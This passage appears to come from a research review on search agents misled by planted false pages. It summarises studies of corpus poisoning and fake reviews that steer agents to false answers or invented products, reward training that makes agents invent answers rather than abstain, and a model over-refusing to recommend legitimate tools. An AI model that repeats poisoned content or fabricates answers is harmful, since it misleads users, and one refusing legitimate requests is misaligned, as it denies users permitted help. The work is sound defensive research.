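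However, a gap of four or five points is about one standard error and is smaller than the variation between training runs. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model twice with the Search-R1 recipe on their own questions, the two agents deferred on 63% and 69% at eight echoes. Their full results table has a larger gap at eight echoes, 69.1% for Search-R1 against 58.8% for the untrained model, but the untrained model's prompt allowed it to decline to answer, while Search-R1's own prompt didn't mention declining. When both used the prompt that allows declining, and neither saw the same passage twice, Search-R1's deferral rate was higher by 1.8 points at one echo, 2.0 at three and 5.9 at eight.

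The researchers also trained three models themselves with an exact-match reward, which allows a more direct comparison:

| Model | Deference, one echo | Three echoes | Eight echoes | Reached the evidence, eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 40.7% | 67.0% | 62.5% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 42.7% | 69.4% | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% | 7.1% |
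| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 35.2% | 59.5% | 67.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 37.3% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 33.8% | 61.3% | 66.7% | 17.6% |

Deference rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, and the average change was about half a point. The two Qwen models deferred about nine points more at eight echoes, but the Llama model deferred less throughout. These figures don't support a general claim that outcome rewards make agents more deferential.

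Training improved evidence reach in all three models and raised the share of all questions they answered correctly with eight echoes present, from 2.8% to 5.3% for the smallest, 5.5% to 8.1% for the 7B model and 3.8% to 9.8% for Llama. A trained agent can defer more often than the model it came from and still give more correct answers, because deference is measured only on questions the agent would otherwise have answered correctly.

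The earlier table shows that the 7B Qwen model's extra deference came from cases where it missed the evidence. Training made the agent more likely to find the evidence, which should have lowered deference. But when it missed the evidence, it adopted the planted answer 82% of the time, compared with 70% before training. If that rate had stayed at 70%, its overall deference at eight echoes would have been about 58%, lower than the untrained model's 62%.

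One possible reason is that the trained agent had stopped declining to answer. An untrained model that sees only echoes can abstain, which doesn't count as deference. This would fit the difference between the models, since the two Qwen models often abstained before training and hardly ever did afterward, while the Llama model seldom abstained to begin with. But it can't be the whole explanation. With the prompt that allowed it to decline, Search-R1 abstained on about a third of the questions whose evidence had been removed, yet it still deferred on 66% when eight echoes were present.

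### Seven agents, one of them trained on a simulator

The seven trained agents come from different research groups. Four have appeared already: Search-R1, R1-Searcher, ReSearch and ZeroSearch. Two more are versions of AutoRefine, which pauses after each search to pick out the useful information. The seventh is AWA-RL, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained to decline questions it can't answer.

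| Agent | Search in training | Deference, one echo | Three echoes | Eight echoes | Reached the evidence, eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Simulator | 53.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 7.3% |
| AutoRefine, from an instruction-tuned model | Wikipedia | 47.8% | 63.0% | 72.2% | 13.0% |
| Search-R1 | Wikipedia | 46.0% | 63.3% | 69.1% | 13.3% |
| ReSearch | Wikipedia | 43.5% | 64.5% | 68.9% | 20.9% |
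| R1-Searcher | Wikipedia | 33.3% | 54.2% | 61.9% | 21.0% |
| AutoRefine, from a base model | Wikipedia | 40.5% | 57.2% | 59.8% | 18.1% |
| AWA-RL | Wikipedia | 48.4% | 55.6% | 58.6% | 19.8% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | None | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% | 7.1% |

None of these agents was trained on the live web. Yang and colleagues cite DeepResearcher, which was, but didn't test it. The audit therefore can't show whether agents trained in closed environments are easier to mislead than agents trained on the web.

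In a rough comparison between simulator and Wikipedia training, the agent trained on a simulator deferred most often at every number of echoes. Its deferral rate was 53.0% at one echo, compared with an average of 43.3% for the six Wikipedia-trained agents. At eight echoes, the rates were 72.9% and 65.1%. This is consistent with the closed-loop argument about simulators.

But there is only one such agent, and at eight echoes it was less than a point worse than one version of AutoRefine. It also differs from the others in ways unrelated to trust. Sun and colleagues trained it on five snippets of about 30 words. In the audit, it instead received three passages of about 100 words from a search engine it had never used, a setup already familiar to the Wikipedia-trained agents.

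ZeroSearch's low evidence reach suggests a more specific weakness, since the agent found the deciding passage about as rarely as the untrained model did. On ordinary questions in the same paper, without planted echoes, it nearly matched Search-R1 on the three single-hop sets (an average of 46.1% against 46.9%) but was well behind on the four multi-hop sets (26.9% against 32.1%). An unfamiliar search engine should have hurt both kinds of question. The pattern would make more sense if the simulator sometimes returned the final answer on the first search, which would have given the agent less practice at searching again. Its high deference could then come partly from stopping early, as Search-R1's did.

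The reward doesn't explain the ranking either. ZeroSearch and R1-Searcher both used F1 as a training reward, yet they had the highest and lowest deference at one echo. Song and colleagues first rewarded R1-Searcher for searching, whether or not its answer was right, and allowed up to eight searches per question. Either choice might have helped it look past the first result, but nobody has tested them separately.

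The starting model seems to matter more than the training text. Two versions of AutoRefine were trained with the same method, but at eight echoes the one built on an instruction-tuned model deferred 72.2% of the time, and the one built on a base model 59.8%. That difference is larger than the one between ZeroSearch and the average Wikipedia-trained agent. This could be because instruction tuning teaches a model to go along with the text it is given.

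### Why guessing replaces "I don't know"

Training has a much clearer effect on abstention. Yang and colleagues removed the evidence for each question from the corpus, repeating their searches until no passage with the answer came up. They told the model that it could abstain. The untrained 7B Qwen model abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of exact-match training, it abstained on between 3% and 14% in three runs. When one trained agent was asked for the childhood nickname that the football player Colin Kaepernick preferred, it invented a plausible one.

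Exact match produces this behavior because a wrong guess costs no more than a refusal. Suppose a wrong answer costs λ instead. A guess that is right with probability *p* then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × λ

which is positive only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is at least 50% sure. With λ = 0.1, the threshold drops to 9%, and under exact match it is zero.

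The training update can also make refusals less likely. If one rollout on a question guesses the right answer by luck, the rollouts that refused get negative scores, and if no rollout is right, nothing changes. Training therefore never makes refusals more likely, even when the agent has good reason to refuse.

An independent comparison found the same loss. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) told an untrained 7B Qwen model and ReSearch to answer "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. The test had only 80 questions. The reported percentages imply that the untrained model gave 15 refusals, 33 correct answers and 32 wrong answers, while ReSearch gave 3 refusals, 41 correct answers and 36 wrong answers. Correct answers therefore replaced most of the lost refusals.

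The abstentions lost in training were also not well targeted. Every model Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there. An untrained model declined almost half of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined nearly as many of the answerable ones. Training removed a general reluctance to answer, along with whatever ability the model had to notice missing evidence.

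A reward for declining to answer can easily make an agent refuse too often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on Wikipedia searches, with and without a small fixed reward for each refusal. Without the reward, the model refused 1.7% of test questions. With a reward of 0.05, it refused 99.9% and got none right.

The cause is probably the way GRPO rescales the rewards for each question. If one rollout declines to answer and four answer wrongly, the rewards are 0.05, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Rescaling gives the refusal +2 and each wrong answer −0.5, the same scores that one correct answer and four wrong ones would get. Yang and colleagues prove that the size of a penalty for wrong answers cancels out in the same way when no rollout is right.

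Zhang, Fan and colleagues got better results by first teaching the model to search from examples, then giving larger rewards for declining questions it usually got wrong. That agent refused 19.2% of test questions. Of the answers it gave, 66.2% were right, compared with 55.9% without the refusal reward, while its overall accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. However, the echo audit recorded no abstentions by AWA-RL when the evidence was missing. In one of the two test sets, 60% of its rollouts on these questions ended with a request for a fifth search, which the audit didn't allow, so the zero is weak evidence of how the agent would have answered.

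### Corpus, reward or starting model

The evidence points to the reward as the cause of lost abstention. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found the same loss in models trained to solve math problems without a search tool or documents. After this training, a 7B Qwen model refused only 9% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. When 10% of the training problems were made unanswerable and refusing those was rewarded, it refused 99%, but its accuracy on ordinary math tests fell by up to seven points. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that taking unanswerable questions out of training largely eliminated refusals. Training can therefore produce the loss without a clean corpus if every question has an answer and refusing is never rewarded.

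The reward also strongly affects faithfulness. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained medical search agents from the same model on the same collection of clinical guidelines, drug information and research abstracts. Before reinforcement learning, 16.5% of the claims in the agent's explanations had no citation or cited a source that didn't support them. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 31.8%, even though accuracy improved by five points. They then withheld the reward for a correct answer unless the cited sources supported every claim, and added smaller reward terms for relevant and efficient searching. The share of uncited or unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was slightly higher again. Zhou and colleagues likewise made a search agent's reasoning more faithful to its documents by rewarding faithfulness at each step.

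These experiments separate the effect of the reward from that of the corpus, but they test a different skill. An agent that accurately cites a false guideline would pass the test in *MedAgent-R1*. Rewarding closer agreement with retrieved text could even make an agent defer to that text more, unless it also learns which texts to believe.

Most of the agents' deference comes from the starting model. In the full results, untrained models already gave up 59–70% of their correct answers at eight echoes, and the trained agents gave up 59–73%. The weakness also affects agents other than small ones trained on Wikipedia. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a single misleading document led general-purpose research agents to adopt a false conclusion in 54.7% of cases on average. Training on clean text may add a little to this tendency in some models, but not in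 all of them.

Two further results in *EchoSpec* suggest that penalizing wrong answers would not solve the problem. The agent trained with such a penalty deferred 69.4% of the time at eight echoes, about the same as the exact-match agent, even though its training corpus apparently included echoes. Removing the penalty from the paper's full method, which also teaches the agent how to search past echoes, roughly halved abstention when the evidence was missing, from 39.6% to 20.6%, but hardly changed deference, which went from 32.4% to 29.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

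A developer could separate the effects of the corpus and the reward by training four copies of one model on the same questions. Two would search a clean corpus and two a corpus with planted false claims. In each pair, one copy would train with an exact-match reward and the other with a reward that penalizes wrong answers. All four would then take the same test, with the same prompt and with false claims that none had seen in training. The developer could also train copies on a simulator and on the live web, with the reward held fixed, to test whether closed environments make agents easier to mislead.

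The test would need to be larger than the existing audit. To detect a five-point difference in deference reliably, it would need about 1,500 questions that each copy answered correctly on the clean corpus, and Search-R1 answered 295 correctly in the audit. Comparing the copies only on questions they all got right would reduce the number required and would also prevent better searchers from being tested on harder questions.

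## How do current agents handle false and low-quality pages?

The echo audit tested small models on a 2018 encyclopedia. Other researchers have tested much stronger models, and one commercial research product, on several kinds of false pages. They add these pages to a private search environment instead of publishing them, then compare the agent's answers with and without the false pages.

### One false article among thousands

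*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tests agents on four miniature internets written by GPT-5, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, including news sites, blogs and conspiracy sites. The laws, companies and events are invented, and Shah and Ozgur dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts. A search returns ten results, each with a title, snippet and domain name. The agent can open any article and has up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. The only change in the adversarial condition is one false article at the top of the first search's results.

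One question asks for an invented 2026 law's maximum penalty for running an unlicensed AI agent in regulated financial markets. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million and attributes it to a study that no other article mentions. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including correct ones, and still gave the same wrong answer.

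| Model | Correct, ordinary results | Correct, false article first | Net loss of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The last two models answered almost nothing correctly to begin with, so their accuracy could hardly fall. The others' confidence stayed high when they were wrong. GPT-5 barely searched more, averaging 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.45 without it.

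People using the same search tool on 50 questions from one of the worlds got 98% right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The questions are therefore answerable, which is the only conclusion Shah and Ozgur draw from the comparison. The comparison probably overstates slightly how well people handle the false article, because the same participants seem to have answered each question in both conditions, and some of them would have seen the correct answer before the false one.

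The researchers told the participants to treat every source as potentially unreliable, but they also prompted the agents to be skeptical and to compare sources where possible.

### A direct answer against scattered records

In the penalty example, several articles state the true answer. For many research questions, no page does, so the agent has to work it out. *DRNOISE* (2026) uses 100 such tasks to test what happens when a false page offers a shortcut.

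One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on March 31, 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can find out by combining a vendor directory with certification and shipping records, or from a separate chain of payment and gate records. Both chains lead to Brindle Components, though no document says so. The researchers then add a short trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication. Deference has the same meaning here as in the echo audit:

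| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

GPT-5.4 also did badly in a different agent framework, MiroFlow, where its accuracy fell by 48 points, from 70% to 22%.

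The false document made GPT-5.4 stop sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. In a run the researchers examined closely, it switched to the false answer on 68 tasks that it had solved before. It had retrieved at least one true record on all 68, but a complete chain of records on only 10. Reasoning ability wasn't the main obstacle, because the model solved all 100 tasks when the researchers gave it all the records without requiring a search, and 91 when they also included the false document.

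A small model in the paper shows how stopping early can produce these results. Suppose that an agent needs *m* more steps of searching to refute a false claim, and that before each step it stops with probability *s*. Even if every search succeeds and the agent reasons perfectly once it has the refutation, it gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

An agent with a 20% chance of stopping at each step has a 67% chance of stopping within five steps. Raising the search limit doesn't change this because the agent stops by choice, which is consistent with the small effect of raising the limit in the echo audit. But stopping can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the three rollouts the researchers describe in detail, the agent gave the false answer after receiving a clear refutation.

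The design is also harsh, since the only document that states an answer is false. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that states the true answer, GPT-5.4's deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. Web pages often state the true answer too, though perhaps not for the kind of question a company would pay an analyst to investigate.

### What makes a false page persuasive?

Zhu and colleagues, whose 54.7% average came up in the last section, studied long research reports instead of short answers. They used two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion, so one that mentioned or refuted it did not count. Without planted documents, no report reached the false conclusions. The researchers then varied one feature at a time:

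| Feature | Reports endorsing the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Apparent authority of the institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news 44.0%, social post 37.5% |
| Place in the search results | Front 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, back 64.5% |
| When the agent met it | Before research 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Number of documents | One 54.7%, three 61.0%, five 58.3% |

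These agents gave somewhat more weight to research papers than to social posts. That is sensible, but anyone can imitate the look of a paper, and the agents seldom checked whether the institution or its findings existed. In *DRNOISE*, an anonymous forum post misled GPT-5.4 on 54.3% of the tasks it had solved before, while a trade review misled it on 84.0% and an official-looking audit report on 82.7%.

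The effect of timing suggests that agents sometimes correct an early mistake as they continue their research. They have no time to do this when a document arrives just before they write the report.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, with live web search on. It endorsed the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the source looked highly authoritative and in 8% when it didn't. They couldn't alter the product's search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources. An agent might reasonably give more weight to a document from its user than to a page it found online, so the rates for web pages could be lower.

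The weak effect of search rank seems to conflict with *Synthetic Web*, where a single false article in first place badly misled agents. Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. They offer this only as a hypothesis because they never tested the article at a lower rank, so their experiment doesn't show whether it has to be first to mislead an agent.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, likewise found that the rank of planted pages had no significant effect on Gemini 3 Flash. They planted three pages, and Zhu and colleagues seem to have done the same, so rank might matter more for a single page. But when Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, placed a single unreliable page last among the results, it still led an agent using GPT-4.1-mini to give an unsafe answer in 90.5% of tests.

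That agent received the text of every result automatically. In *Synthetic Web*, the agent uses snippets to decide which articles to open, so the false article's rank could determine whether the agent reads it. Rank may therefore affect what an agent reads more than what it believes. Shah and Ozgur could test this by moving the article to fifth or tenth place and recording how often agents open it.

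Evidence is also mixed on whether more sources make agents more likely to endorse a claim. The open-source frameworks in Zhu and colleagues' study were hardly more likely to endorse a claim after five documents than after one, but Gemini Deep Research's endorsement rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. Chen, Ren and colleagues found a similar rise for Gemini 3 Flash, from 39% with one page to 77% with three that seemed to come from different kinds of source. Repeating a single source had almost no effect. The model apparently discounted plain repetition but treated pages from seemingly different publishers as independent confirmation, although the same researchers had made all the pages.

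### True pages can mislead too

An accurate page can mislead an agent if it answers a slightly different question. At the 2017 Academy Awards, the presenters announced *La La Land* as Best Picture before the organizers corrected the winner to *Moonlight*. An agent asked for the official winner will be wrong if it copies the answer from a page that names the film announced first. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mistake. The researchers altered questions slightly so that the answers changed, added pages that correctly answer the altered versions, and asked agents the original questions.

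Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across three models and four sets of 100 questions. Tongyi DeepResearch lost 8.9 points on average, GPT-5 mini lost 8.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 0.3. The largest drop on a single set was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch on xbench-DeepSearch.

Gemini's small loss doesn't necessarily mean it read more carefully. On xbench-DeepSearch, it opened an added page in only 2 of the 100 rollouts the researchers examined, while Tongyi DeepResearch did so in 74. Gemini's average also includes a 9.3-point gain on one question set. A true fact about a neighboring question can be a useful clue, and Gemini used one that way in one rollout.

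The pages behind these errors were accurate, so checking the reliability of the source would not have prevented them. The agent has to compare each condition in the question with what the page is about. ZeroSearch's training data happens to include the same problem, in the snippets that give an air date for the wrong season of *Empire*.

### Low-quality pages in ordinary search results

Experiments with planted pages can't show how often an agent meets bad pages in normal use. Dong and colleagues collected 8,933 top-ranked results for the kinds of questions users ask, and judged that 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites.

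The researchers also asked an agent built on a small Qwen model 1,000 health questions, with and without search. Searching reversed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them. When the researchers read these cases, they found that the agent had often become more willing to accept risky or unproven treatments.

An agent that runs dozens of searches may also rely on fewer sources than its reports suggest. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave three open research agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs they retrieved were on sites where the public can contribute content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing products.

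In a simulation, the researchers added a short promotional text to one of these pages. When a search returned the altered text, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the promoted item. The researchers did not attack any commercial agent, but they found that 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to such sites. Excluding these sites stopped the attack but made the reports worse, perhaps because other people's experience is often the best evidence about a restaurant or software.

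False pages have misled commercial chatbots outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a television investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

### Do newer models do better?

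Some recent models resist false pages well in some tests. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked 13 models for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted how often each agent endorsed a planted product or service. The rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Pages that seemed to confirm one another were far more effective than pages with hidden instructions to the agent, which almost never worked.

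Bi and colleagues published a harder test in September 2026, with newer models. They added pages promoting invented brands to a collection of 72,039 real web pages and asked for shopping advice. At the first of three levels, the pages simply praise the brand. At the second, the praise is part of an ordinary-looking guide or review, and at the third it comes with apparent support such as certificates and user ratings. The table covers four of the ten models. It shows how often an agent that met the invented brand went on to recommend it, first with a standard prompt and then with one that urges caution:

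| Model | Bare praise | Guide or review | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7%, then 17.2% | 38.6%, then 19.6% | 51.6%, then 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3%, then 33.3% | 47.6%, then 49.2% | 46.8%, then 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5%, then 10.9% | 32.3%, then 24.2% | 35.9%, then 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7%, then 35.5% | 59.3%, then 42.6% | 69.4%, then 60.3% |

Each rate seems to be based on only about 60 questions, which gives it a standard error of around six points. The totals also include weak recommendations, such as calling a brand worth considering. Even so, most of these models, which were among the most capable available in mid-2026, recommended nonexistent products in at least a third of cases.

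A good score on one of these tests does not reliably predict a good score on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed nothing in Chen, Ren and colleagues' test, yet Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from the same developer, was often misled in this one. The failures persist at least up to the models in the table, but none of the experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

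A low rate can also come from rejecting too much. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. Without any planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of the ten answers, while GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers to all ten. With pages promoting an invented add-on, Claude refused to recommend it every time, and GPT-5.4-mini supplied the command to install it every time. Neither model showed source skepticism here, because neither adjusted its answer to the quality of the evidence. (In smaller checks, Claude didn't reject other legitimate tools.)

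### Does telling the agent to check help?

Warnings help a little in most of these studies, and considerably in a few:

- A general instruction to verify evidence lowered GPT-5.4's deference in *DRNOISE* from 84.0% to 69.1%. Instructions that distinguish summaries from underlying records lowered it to about 20%, but they come close to giving away the trick.
- Telling GPT-5 mini to keep to the exact conditions of the question reduced how often it gave the neighboring answer in *Lazy Grounding*, from 20.7% to 14.3%.
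- A defensive prompt cut the endorsement rate of Gemini 3 Flash from 31.4% to 24.6% in Chen, Ren and colleagues' study, and that of MiniMax-M2.7 from 17.4% to 6.1%.
- Dong and colleagues found that a reminder about unreliable websites was largely ineffective.

Agents often accept unreliable pages even though their underlying models can identify some of them when asked. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini screen pages before an agent saw them. It caught 44.2% of the unreliable ones and roughly halved the rate of unsafe answers. When the same model was the agent, it usually accepted such pages. Zhu and colleagues tested research agents only on documents that five models had all identified as misleading when asked to check them. Agents built on three of those models still often endorsed the documents' false conclusions.

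Forcing an agent to keep searching can work better than warning it. Dong and colleagues allowed a GPT-4.1-mini agent up to nine searches. It gave unsafe answers in 74.3% of tests when it could stop early and in 36.7% when it had to use all nine. Forced searching also helped in the echo audit, but much less when there were many copies of the false claim.

Bi and colleagues found that a cautious prompt raised the share of agents that sought and obtained independent evidence about the invented brand from about 2% to 17%. They conclude that agents rarely turn this checking into a better answer. However, in 17 of the 23 cautious-prompt rollouts where the agent first favored the brand and then obtained independent evidence, it dropped the recommendation. The sample is small, but it suggests that checking usually works and that the main problem is how seldom agents do it.

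### Did clean training cause these failures?

These agents accept a direct answer, stop searching and remain confident. We would expect roughly these habits from training on text that is nearly always true, but instruction tuning could also produce them. If either cause would lead to the same failures, we can't use those failures to tell which one is responsible.

Outside researchers would need to know how Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were trained to tell which explanation accounts for their very different results in Chen, Ren and colleagues' test, but developers rarely disclose this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes their training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. That description is too general to show whether the models practiced searching on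 live, stored or invented pages. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the same release, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

Tongyi DeepResearch practiced on a copy of Wikipedia and finished its training on the live web. It had the largest average loss in *Lazy Grounding*, so live training did not protect it from misusing true pages. This result covers only one agent and one kind of error, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues had no version of the agent trained only in a closed environment for comparison.

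Gemini Deep Research endorsed false conclusions even with live search available to check them. This is weaker evidence about training, because an agent's web access during a test doesn't show where it learned to search.

Training with live search might not teach agents much skepticism about pages in any case, because about 96% of the top results in Dong and colleagues' sample came from sites that were not obviously poor.

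How developers run a model also affects how often it gives unsafe answers. GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of Dong and colleagues' tests when it received one set of search results, and in 57.4% when it worked, with the same weights, inside a research framework that planned several searches. An outsider who tests a commercial product sees the combined effect of its training, prompt and search software, and can't tell from the answers how much each contributed.

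## Can misleading documents in training teach an agent to doubt?

Adding false documents to training may make an agent more careful, and researchers who train their own agents can measure whether it does. But unless the documents meet several conditions, the agent may learn nothing from them or learn the wrong thing.

### What a false document has to do

An outcome reward discourages trust only when trust leads to a wrong answer. A useful training document therefore contains a wrong answer that the agent would otherwise accept. Most of ZeroSearch's noisy results are irrelevant filler and contain no such answer.

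The agent also needs a way to get the right answer, from another page or from memory. If all its rollouts on a question end in the same false answer, the question has no effect on the update.

Finally, the style of a false document must not show that it is false. If every false document in training is gushing and undated, an agent can earn the full reward by rejecting that style, and it will then accept a false document that is sober and dated. To prevent this, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), who add invented documents to real search results in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, match each added document to the results around it and insert it at a random position. They also add the same number of documents to every type of example, so that an agent can't use the count to tell the types apart.

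Even a perfectly convincing fake document teaches doubt only if the answer key contains the true answer. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) presents a collection of documents with swapped names, meant to train models to follow their documents. It rewards models for giving the swapped name, so it doesn't teach doubt, although the documents look ideal for that purpose.

### Five versions of one corpus

The most thorough attempt to train doubt in search agents is the second half of *EchoSpec*, the paper behind the echo audit. Yang, Zeng and Li change the Wikipedia corpus in five ways, each with a known correct response. They trained on other questions, but the audit's question about when William Randolph Hearst entered publishing makes the changes easy to follow:

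| Change to the corpus | What the agent may find | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate the evidence | Several paraphrases of the passage that gives 1887 | 1887 |
| Add false echoes | Unsupported passages that give 1890 | 1887 |
| Add true echoes | The same passages, with 1887 in place of 1890 | 1887 |
| Rewrite the evidence | Hearst's own article, edited to give 1890 | 1890 |
| Delete the evidence | Nothing that gives the year | Abstain |

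Simple rules each fail on at least one row of this table. An agent that follows the majority gets the second row wrong, one that relies on memory gets the fourth wrong, and one that always answers gets the last wrong.

The fourth row also shows that the agent learns to look past unsupported claims until it finds the Wikipedia article, but never to doubt the article itself. Training treats the article as the authority and rewards answers that match it. If a vandal had changed Hearst's date in the article, a perfectly trained agent would report the false date.

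### Guided practice

Untrained agents rarely keep searching past the first documents that repeat a misleading claim, so reinforcement learning would have few successes to learn from. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had the same problem in their text game.

Yang and colleagues therefore started with demonstrations. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a note naming the articles that lead to the evidence, and told it to look up the people and things in the question instead of the answer in the echoes. They kept a rollout only if it found the evidence and answered correctly or, when the evidence was gone, searched at least three times before abstaining. They also required each linking article's name to appear in the question or the search results before the model searched for it, which stopped the model from jumping straight to articles it knew about only from the note.

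They then removed the note and trained a smaller agent to imitate the 3,582 rollouts that passed. Without the note, these rollouts appear to show a searcher being careful without help.

### A price on wrong answers

Reinforcement learning follows for 200 steps. For each question, the agent makes six attempts on the ordinary corpus and six on an altered one. The rewards are:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
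| Correct answer, evidence retrieved | 1 |
| Abstention, evidence deleted | 1 |
| Correct answer, evidence not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstention, evidence available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −λ |

The agent also earns up to 0.45 for retrieving the evidence and the articles that lead to it. This bonus is the same whatever the agent answers, so it encourages searching without affecting the choice between answering and abstaining.

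Whether the agent should answer depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. If the agent has retrieved the evidence, it should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% at λ = 1 and 75% at λ = 3. If the evidence exists but the agent hasn't retrieved it, a correct answer earns only 0.25, so the threshold rises to λ/(0.25 + λ). Yang and colleagues set λ to a mild 0.1, which puts the threshold at 9% with the evidence and 29% without it.

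In practice the agent needs more confidence than this to answer, because it doesn't know whether the evidence exists. The researchers deleted it in about one rollout in eight. If an agent hasn't found the evidence and puts the chance of deletion at one in eight, abstaining might now earn 1. Answering then has the higher expected reward only if the agent is at least 73% sure that its answer would be right if the evidence exists. Once the chance of deletion passes about 19%, abstaining has the higher expected reward even if the agent is certain. The reward therefore encourages an agent to abstain whenever its search fails, even when it remembers the answer.

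### Why ordinary GRPO removes the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels λ when no rollout is right. If one of six rollouts abstains and the other five are wrong, the abstention's reward is 5λ/6 above the average and each wrong answer's is λ/6 below it. The standard deviation is √5 × λ/6, so the advantage is +2.24 for the abstention and −0.45 for each wrong answer, whether λ is 0.1 or 3.

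The penalty still matters when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. But with this version of GRPO and λ = 0.1, abstention on answerable questions reached 61–79% within 50 steps.

Yang and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average without dividing. With λ still at 0.1, one correct answer among five wrong ones then gets a push 11 times as strong as one abstention among five wrong ones. The penalty also became adjustable. In simpler training runs, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on questions with deleted evidence from 31.3% to 44.9% and lowered accuracy on the clean corpus from 24.7% to 20.9%.

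### What the training achieved

The table shows the three models after the full training:

| Model | Deference, one echo | Deference, eight echoes | Reached the evidence, eight echoes | Correct answers, eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3% | 30.4% | 22.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1% | 30.6% | 26.5% | 17.2% |

With exact-match training, the same models deferred on 67–72% of questions at eight echoes and answered only 5–10% correctly. The improvement also carried over to search engines the agents had not used in training. At eight echoes, the 7B agent deferred on 29.4% of questions with another vector-based engine and on 25.1% with keyword search. The gains are large, but the agents still missed the evidence about three times out of four.

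Both stages mattered. For the 7B model, the demonstrations alone lowered deference at eight echoes to 47.2%, while reinforcement learning with the penalty alone left it at 69.4%. Demonstrations from the 32B model worked better than the 7B model's own, even though the 32B model deferred on 63% of questions when it had no note. When the 7B model produced its own demonstrations with the help of the notes, final deference was 51.5%.

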